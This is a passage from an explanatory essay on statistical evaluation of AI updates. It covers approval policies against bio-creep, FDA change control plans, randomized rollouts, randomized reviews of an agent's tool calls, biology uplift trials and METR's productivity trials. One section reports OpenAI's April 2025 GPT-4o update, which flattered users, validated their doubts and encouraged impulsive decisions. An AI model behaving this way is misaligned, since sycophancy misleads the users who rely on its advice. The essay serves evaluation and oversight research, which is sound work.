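In the simulation of gradual decline, each of up to 200 proposals is 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that gets worse alternates with each step. Every proposal is acceptable when compared with the one before it, but after two steps both measures have fallen by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposals improve for 15 steps, then alternate between ten steps of getting worse and ten of getting better. In a third, every proposal is about four points better than the current version on both measures. The table shows sensitivity averaged over 50 runs. The first two columns of results give the sensitivity of the last approved version, and the third gives the average sensitivity over the whole simulation.

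| Policy | Compares each proposal with | Gradual decline | Rise and fall | Fast improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing, keeps the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Blind | Nothing, approves everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Baseline | The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Reset | The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| BAC | All approved versions | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
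| BABR | All approved versions | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

Under gradual decline, Reset approved about ten versions, and sensitivity fell by seven points. The software then missed about 29% of patients with the disease, compared with 21% at the start. Baseline avoided this, but it lost much of the improvement when the quality of the proposals rose and fell, because versions that were worse than their predecessors could still perform better than the first one.

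Of the policies that allowed updates, only BAC and BABR controlled errors in both simulations. BAC, named after the "bad approval count", requires a proposal to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. It tests the proposal against the oldest version first and stops at the first failure. Its error budget limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of about 15 proposals. Each proposal uses part of the budget, which becomes available again when the proposal leaves the window. BABR enlarges the budget whenever a version proves superior to the previous benchmark, so a manufacturer with real improvements can get later ones approved more easily.

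This protection delays good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, BAC and BABR reached about the same final sensitivity as the other policies that allowed updates, but more slowly, so their average sensitivity was lower. Reset also did slightly better than both when proposals rose and fell in quality. The case against Reset depends on how likely a steady decline is. Feng and colleagues designed the simulation of steady decline to produce bio-creep, but they argue that well-meaning manufacturers could cause it too, for example by simplifying a product to make it cheaper.

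The error control also assumes that the versions' relative performance stays about the same over time. In a simulation where it kept changing, BAC approved versions that looked better only at certain moments, and average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for keeping the first version. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), notes that earlier methods control the error rate only if all the data come from the same distribution, and studies policies for data whose distribution changes.

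A chatbot developer faces such changes constantly, so it should rerun the reference versions on recent inputs. The margin would also have to be smaller, because a loss of five percentage points is modest for software that detects 79% of cases but would let a 1% failure rate rise to 6%. Feng and colleagues found that no policy could control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approval of updates in between.

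### Predetermined change control plans

Feng and colleagues were responding to a 2019 proposal from the FDA to approve some changes to AI medical devices in advance. Congress gave the idea a legal basis in December 2022. A manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. If the FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission, even if they would normally require one.

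The FDA issued final guidance in December 2024 and published the current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. The guidance isn't binding. It recommends that a plan contain three parts, which the 2024 edition describes in detail:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and how the device should perform afterwards.
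- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the criteria that each new version must meet.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

A plan can cover both retraining by engineers and updates the software makes automatically, but it doesn't give the manufacturer general permission to let the device learn by itself, put it to new uses or replace the model without limits (*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*).

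In the impact assessment, the manufacturer should compare the device with each individual change to the unmodified device, explain how the changes affect one another, and describe their cumulative effect, according to a summary by the software vendor Greenlight Guru. If a new device claims substantial equivalence to one with a plan, the law requires the manufacturer to compare it with the version from before any planned changes, so losses under one plan can't lower the standard for the next device. A longer chain of comparisons is still possible, because the new device can later serve as the comparison for another.

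*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve under such a plan. Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose a lung disease from scans, and version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The researchers, some of whom work for Fibresolve's maker, IMVARIA, ran both versions on data from the 300 patients in the study that had supported the original authorization. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. Version 2 easily met the plan's non-inferiority margin of ten percentage points on both measures.

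The result is good evidence that version 2 isn't much worse, but weak evidence that it is better. The published figures imply that it corrected eight of version 1's errors and reversed two of its correct verdicts, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. The margin was also generous, since a version with a sensitivity just above 31% would have been within it despite finding about a quarter fewer of the patients with the disease. Comparing version 2 with the originally authorized version prevents drift, but testing every later version on the same 300 patients would gradually favour changes that happen to suit those patients. Feng and colleagues' policies avoid this by using only newly collected data.

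Few manufacturers use these plans so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized between 2023 and 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*), and the researchers could not identify what was discouraging manufacturers. The consultancy Innolitics, in its *2025 Year in Review*, counted plans for 30 of the 295 devices cleared in 2025 (10%). Use may be growing, but the two counts may also differ in method.

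Regulators are extending the approach. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on such plans for medical devices in general. The EU's AI Act also exempts changes from a new assessment if the provider defined them during the first one, but the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

There is little experience with plans for systems like chatbots. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA had authorized about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026, but apparently none based on generative AI. Fibresolve gives a yes-or-no answer to one medical question, so its manufacturer could test an update by measuring two error rates. A chatbot developer would have to decide in advance which of the model's many behaviours to test and how much worse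 each may get.

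## When randomization is needed, and cheaper ways to do it

If a developer randomly chooses which users get an update, the groups differ at the start only by luck, even in ways that nobody has recorded. The ordinary error bar already covers luck, so the developer doesn't have to add a term for hidden bias. Whether randomizing is worth the trouble depends on how people respond to the system, how large the bias could otherwise be, who would otherwise get the update, and how serious a wrong answer would be.

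A paired comparison is enough if the developer in the running example claims only that the new version gives fewer undesired answers to a fixed set of questions. But whether people who use the service receive fewer undesired responses also depends on how they react, and neither a benchmark nor a replay includes their reactions.

A trial is also needed because hidden bias of the size estimated from drug studies could account for a 20% reduction in undesired responses, which is at least as large as the expected effect. This reason would not apply to an update that removed 90% of undesired responses.

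Bias is worse when adoption depends on risk or motivation, as when users choose whether to turn on a new filter. In the running example, starting the release with business customers creates this problem, while starting with a few countries for technical reasons mostly avoids it.

For a service with ten million responses a day, wrongly rejecting the update would allow 20,000 undesired responses a day that it would have prevented. Wrongly accepting a useless update does little harm if it only rewords an instruction. It is more harmful if the update makes the model refuse harmless requests, or if the company then builds the same technique into its next three models. A developer could reasonably skip the trial for the reworded instruction but insist on one for a strict filter.

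### Letting chance decide who gets the update first

Companies often release updates gradually anyway, so a randomized comparison can cost little more than a different way of choosing who goes first. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a routine test of this kind, in which a small number of users try a promising model before its release. For the running example, a user-level comparison would have five steps:

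1. Choose one main outcome and fix the grading instructions.
2. Draw two groups of users at random. One gets the new version and the other stays on the old one.
3. Run both versions on the same days, with the same filters, features and instructions apart from the update.
4. Grade a random sample of responses from each group without telling the graders which version wrote them.
5. Compare everyone in the two groups as chance assigned them, including people who hardly used the service.

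The developer assigns each user to a single version because one response affects what the person types next. The comparison needs about 35,000 graded responses per version if each user contributes one, and more if each user contributes several.

The last step is needed because the update could annoy people who ask about medicines and make them leave, which would lower the share of undesired responses even if no answer had improved. The developer should therefore also compare how many people in each group keep asking such questions. Because the groups were alike at the start, a gap larger than chance would explain is an effect of the update.

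Far fewer responses need grading if failures are concentrated. Suppose all undesired responses follow the 5% of messages that a simple program flags as risky. Among responses to those messages, the undesired rate falls from 20% to 16%, and grading about 1,400 responses per version is enough to detect the drop. The program should check only the first message each user sends after joining the trial, because the version may have influenced the user's later messages.

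After the main release, the developer can temporarily keep a small random group of users on the old version. If the developer grades many times as many responses from updated users, it needs only about 19,400 responses from the group on the old version. One per cent of users on the large service would produce that many in five hours, but a full week would include weekend use. Keeping the group longer shows whether the benefit fades as users learn to get around a filter. If the group skips several updates in a row, the comparison measures the updates' combined effect in ordinary use.

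Some updates can't be released user by user, for instance because a business wants all its employees on the same version. The developer can then randomize the release dates by group. Suppose the service operates in 20 countries, and ten chosen at random get the update in May and the rest in June. The developer compares how the rate changed from April to May in the two groups, which is the difference-in-differences calculation from earlier. Because the order is random, it can't depend on complaints or risk. Local events then contribute random error, which shrinks as the number of countries grows. If each country's rate drifts by 0.05 percentage points for local reasons, the standard error is 0.07 points with one country per group and about 0.02 with ten.

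With very few countries, drawing lots doesn't help much. There are only 20 ways to choose three countries out of six, so even the most extreme possible result would occur by chance 5% of the time.

### Trials inside a registry

Medical researchers have cut the cost of large trials by running them inside registries that hospitals already maintain. The best-known example, a Scandinavian trial called TASTE published in 2013, tested whether doctors treating a heart attack should suck the clot out of the blocked artery before widening it. Swedish hospitals recorded such procedures in a national registry, which the researchers used to enrol 7,244 patients, assign them at random and collect most of the data. After 30 days, 2.8% of those who had the clot removed had died, compared with 3.0% of the others, a ratio of 0.94 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.72 to 1.22.

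TASTE gave doctors good reason not to remove clots routinely. But its confidence interval includes a 20% reduction in deaths, the same relative gain as in the running example. To detect that reduction from a starting rate of 3.0%, the researchers would have needed about 11,500 patients per group, three times as many as they had.

A chatbot company's logs can serve as the registry when the outcome is the chatbot's response. If the outcome is harm to people, the trial needs records from elsewhere. A health service that offers its patients a chatbot could randomly choose which clinics get an update first, then count the emergency visits it already records.

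### Randomizing checks within an agent's task

An agent makes many decisions in one task, and a developer may want to know which are worth checking. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) propose choosing at random whether to check each one. In one of their experiments, an agent handled requests from simulated customers of an online shop. Before each tool call, such as one to cancel an order, a new random draw determined whether the action went ahead directly or a stronger model reviewed it first. The reviewer could approve the action, replace it or ask the customer for more information.

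Let *Y* be the final outcome, *H* everything recorded before a coin toss, and *A* the result of the toss, with 1 for a review. Then

effect of a review = E[*Y* | *H*, *A* = 1] − E[*Y* | *H*, *A* = 0]

where E stands for an average. Averaging this over all proposed cancellations, for example, gives the effect of reviewing a cancellation while later reviews remain random. The estimate needs no assumptions about how the agent works. The reweighting of old logs described earlier requires known probabilities and some variation in what the system did, and coin tosses supply both.

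Estimating what would happen if the developer reviewed only cancellations is harder. If an agent makes ten tool calls, only about one run in a thousand will contain no reviews. Few recorded runs therefore follow any particular rule. Sawarni and colleagues compensate with a statistical model, which gives valid intervals only if its assumptions about the effects are right. They checked the model on nine rules by running each rule directly 456 times. For all nine, the model's intervals overlapped those from the direct runs.

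For an agent based on the small model GPT-5 nano, reviews improved success for cancellations and item changes, but the result for payment changes was unclear. In a second benchmark, reviewing all calls about time and calculations raised the score by 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8), while reviewing one tool that constructs timestamps raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). The 6.9-point gain is less convincing than it looks because the benchmark had 49 overlapping groups of tool calls, and the intervals don't correct for the number of groups. If no review had any effect, two or three of the 49 intervals would exclude zero on average. The researchers recommend testing promising checks again in separate trials.

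They also used small models and simulated tasks, so the results are weak evidence about which checks a leading agent needs. But the design could work on a live service. A developer unwilling to skip existing safeguards could keep them all and randomize only an additional review.

### A randomized test with the wrong outcome

Random assignment shows whether an update changed the outcomes the developer measured. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

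Offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the users who tried it in the randomized comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation of sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the positive results. It completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later.

The comparison may well have been accurate. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses, and patterns of use, and people often enjoy being agreed with. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training signal, so it trained the model partly on the kind of feedback it later used to judge the update. The update improved user approval, which was a surrogate outcome, but made the advice worse.

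OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised among other things to let more users test models and give direct feedback before release. More feedback of the same kind would only have measured approval more precisely. According to its later account, OpenAI now also tests for sycophancy before release and will block a release because of qualitative warnings even when user tests look good. Graders could have found the problem with the same randomized groups by reading a sample of responses from each and counting those that endorsed a bad idea.

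OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. Separate randomized tests of each change would not have detected such an interaction, so the final combination should also be tested.

### A randomized trial with too few successes

AI companies worry that their models could help novices make biological weapons. Researchers test this with uplift studies, which compare people who have AI help with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that resemble the steps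 of producing a virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a model to all five tasks to get more out of the data. It estimated that AI made novices 1.42 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62. The result is evidence against a tenfold uplift, but it can't show whether there was a modest one.

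A trial this size would be even less useful for testing a safeguard. To detect whether a new filter reduces novices' success by a fifth, from 6.6% to 5.3%, a company would need about 5,000 people per group by the usual formula, or 65 times as many as in this trial. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares earlier uplift studies, lists several with 30 participants or fewer.

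An easier task can produce a clearer result, but it measures something different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and wrote code on a computer, which doesn't require keeping cells alive. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

Some researchers think uplift studies should not aim for statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for rich description of how AI helps or fails to help, partly because regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Such description is valuable because it can reveal differences that a count of finished tasks misses. Hong and colleagues' step-by-step records revealed one such difference. For 21 of the 22 stages they tracked, more people reached the stage with AI than without it. But description can't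 show whether a safeguard reduced success by a fifth.

### When participants avoid the comparison group

People often misjudge how much a tool helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%).

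This result doesn't hold everywhere. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024) ran a randomized trial with 96 Google engineers and estimated that AI made them about 21% faster on a set task, with a wide confidence interval. The programmers in METR's study knew their own projects well, which may have left less for AI to add. Still, if 16 professionals can misjudge whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work, users' opinions are weak evidence that a safety update has made them slightly safer.

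When METR tried to repeat its trial from August 2025, programmers had become much more attached to AI. More of them declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without it (METR, 2026). Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason, and some never finished tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

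A coin toss makes the two groups of tasks comparable, but only for the tasks that people submit. Suppose AI cuts the time needed by 40% on a third of tasks and has no effect on the rest, an average saving of about 13% if all tasks are equally long. If programmers hold back half of the tasks where AI helps, the measured saving will be only 8%.

In METR's new data, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten returning programmers (from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for 47 new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). METR believes the true savings are probably larger, but calls its data only very weak evidence of their size. It is considering assigning each programmer to work either always or never with AI. Programmers could then no longer hold back individual tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the trial would have less statistical power.

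A chatbot company avoids most of this problem by assigning versions to existing users, who don't have to volunteer. The problem returns if users can switch back to the old version or open an account with a competitor. It also returns with volunteer testers, such as those in the opt-in "alpha" phase that OpenAI considered after the sycophancy episode. Such testers can spot faults, but their results may not apply to people who would never sign up.

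### Objections and replies

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects 33 recommendations that answer some of the usual objections. They are meant for trials that give people access to AI or withhold it, not for comparisons of two model versions, but most of the advice carries over. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

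The most serious objection to a randomized trial is that it withholds a protection from people who might need it. In the running example, a comparison group that receives 35,000 responses from the old version will see about 70 more undesired ones than it would have with the update. But the developer doesn't yet know that the update works, and the sycophancy episode shows that an update can make things worse. If a faulty update raised the rate from 1.0% to 1.2%, releasing it to everyone would cause 20,000 extra undesired responses every day. A gradual release also makes some users wait, whether or not they are chosen at random.

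This reply is weaker for a retained group. One per cent of the large service's users would receive about 200 extra undesired responses a day, or 73,000 in a year. The developer should therefore set an end date and release the update to them as soon as the question is settled. The guidelines recommend setting stopping rules in advance and offering participants in the comparison group access to AI after the study. They also call for informed consent, which a company does not obtain if its users never learn they are in a trial.

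Withholding a safety measure from some users to run a trial is sometimes indefensible. If tests on fixed inputs show that an update removes nine tenths of the responses that encourage suicide, all users should get it without waiting for a trial to confirm the result. The developer can still randomize a detail whose value is uncertain, such as whether the model offers a hotline number at once or asks a question first.

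Another objection is that users affect one another. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI safety evaluations, warns that people in the comparison group of an uplift study may use AI after hours or exchange information with other participants. In Hong and colleagues' trial, four of the 76 people assigned to work without AI admitted to using it occasionally. Such mixing between groups makes an effect look smaller. If a tenth of the comparison group in the running example used the new version through a second account, the difference would shrink from 0.20 to 0.18 points, and the developer would need almost a quarter more responses to detect it.

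The guidelines recommend randomizing whole groups, such as companies or school classes, whose members mostly influence each other. This takes more data. The required sample doubles if each company provides 50 graded responses and the correlation between responses from the same company is 0.02.

Randomizing groups does not solve every problem of this kind. When only 1% of users have a new filter, few people look for a workaround. Once everyone has it, a single user can find a workaround and post it online, and others can then use it without searching for one themselves. A small trial can therefore overstate the filter's lasting benefit.

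Critics also point out that AI systems change faster than researchers can finish a trial. In Hong and colleagues' study, participants gained access to two new models during the last few weeks, so the result is an average over several versions. The guidelines recommend fixing the version in advance and watching for unannounced changes. A company testing its own model can do this more easily than outside researchers, and its trial may take only a week. If the model urgently needs a fix, the company can apply it to both groups. The comparison is still fair, but it then partly measures the update's effect in combination with the fix.

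Because the field is new and false findings could set bad precedents, the guidelines also set a *p*-value threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. In the running example, this would raise the required sample from about 35,000 responses per version to about 59,000. The guidelines allow a less strict threshold for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group, a size most rollout experiments could easily reach.

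No study design can make up for having too few incidents. With the ten reports of serious harm a month assumed earlier, a trial that splits all users equally between the two versions would take almost six years to detect a 20% reduction. Keeping a random half of users on the old version through ten small updates that together reduce reports by 26% would still take more than three years, and withholding that many improvements from half of all users would be hard to justify. A trial can instead measure a more common surrogate outcome, such as answers that recommend a dangerous dose.
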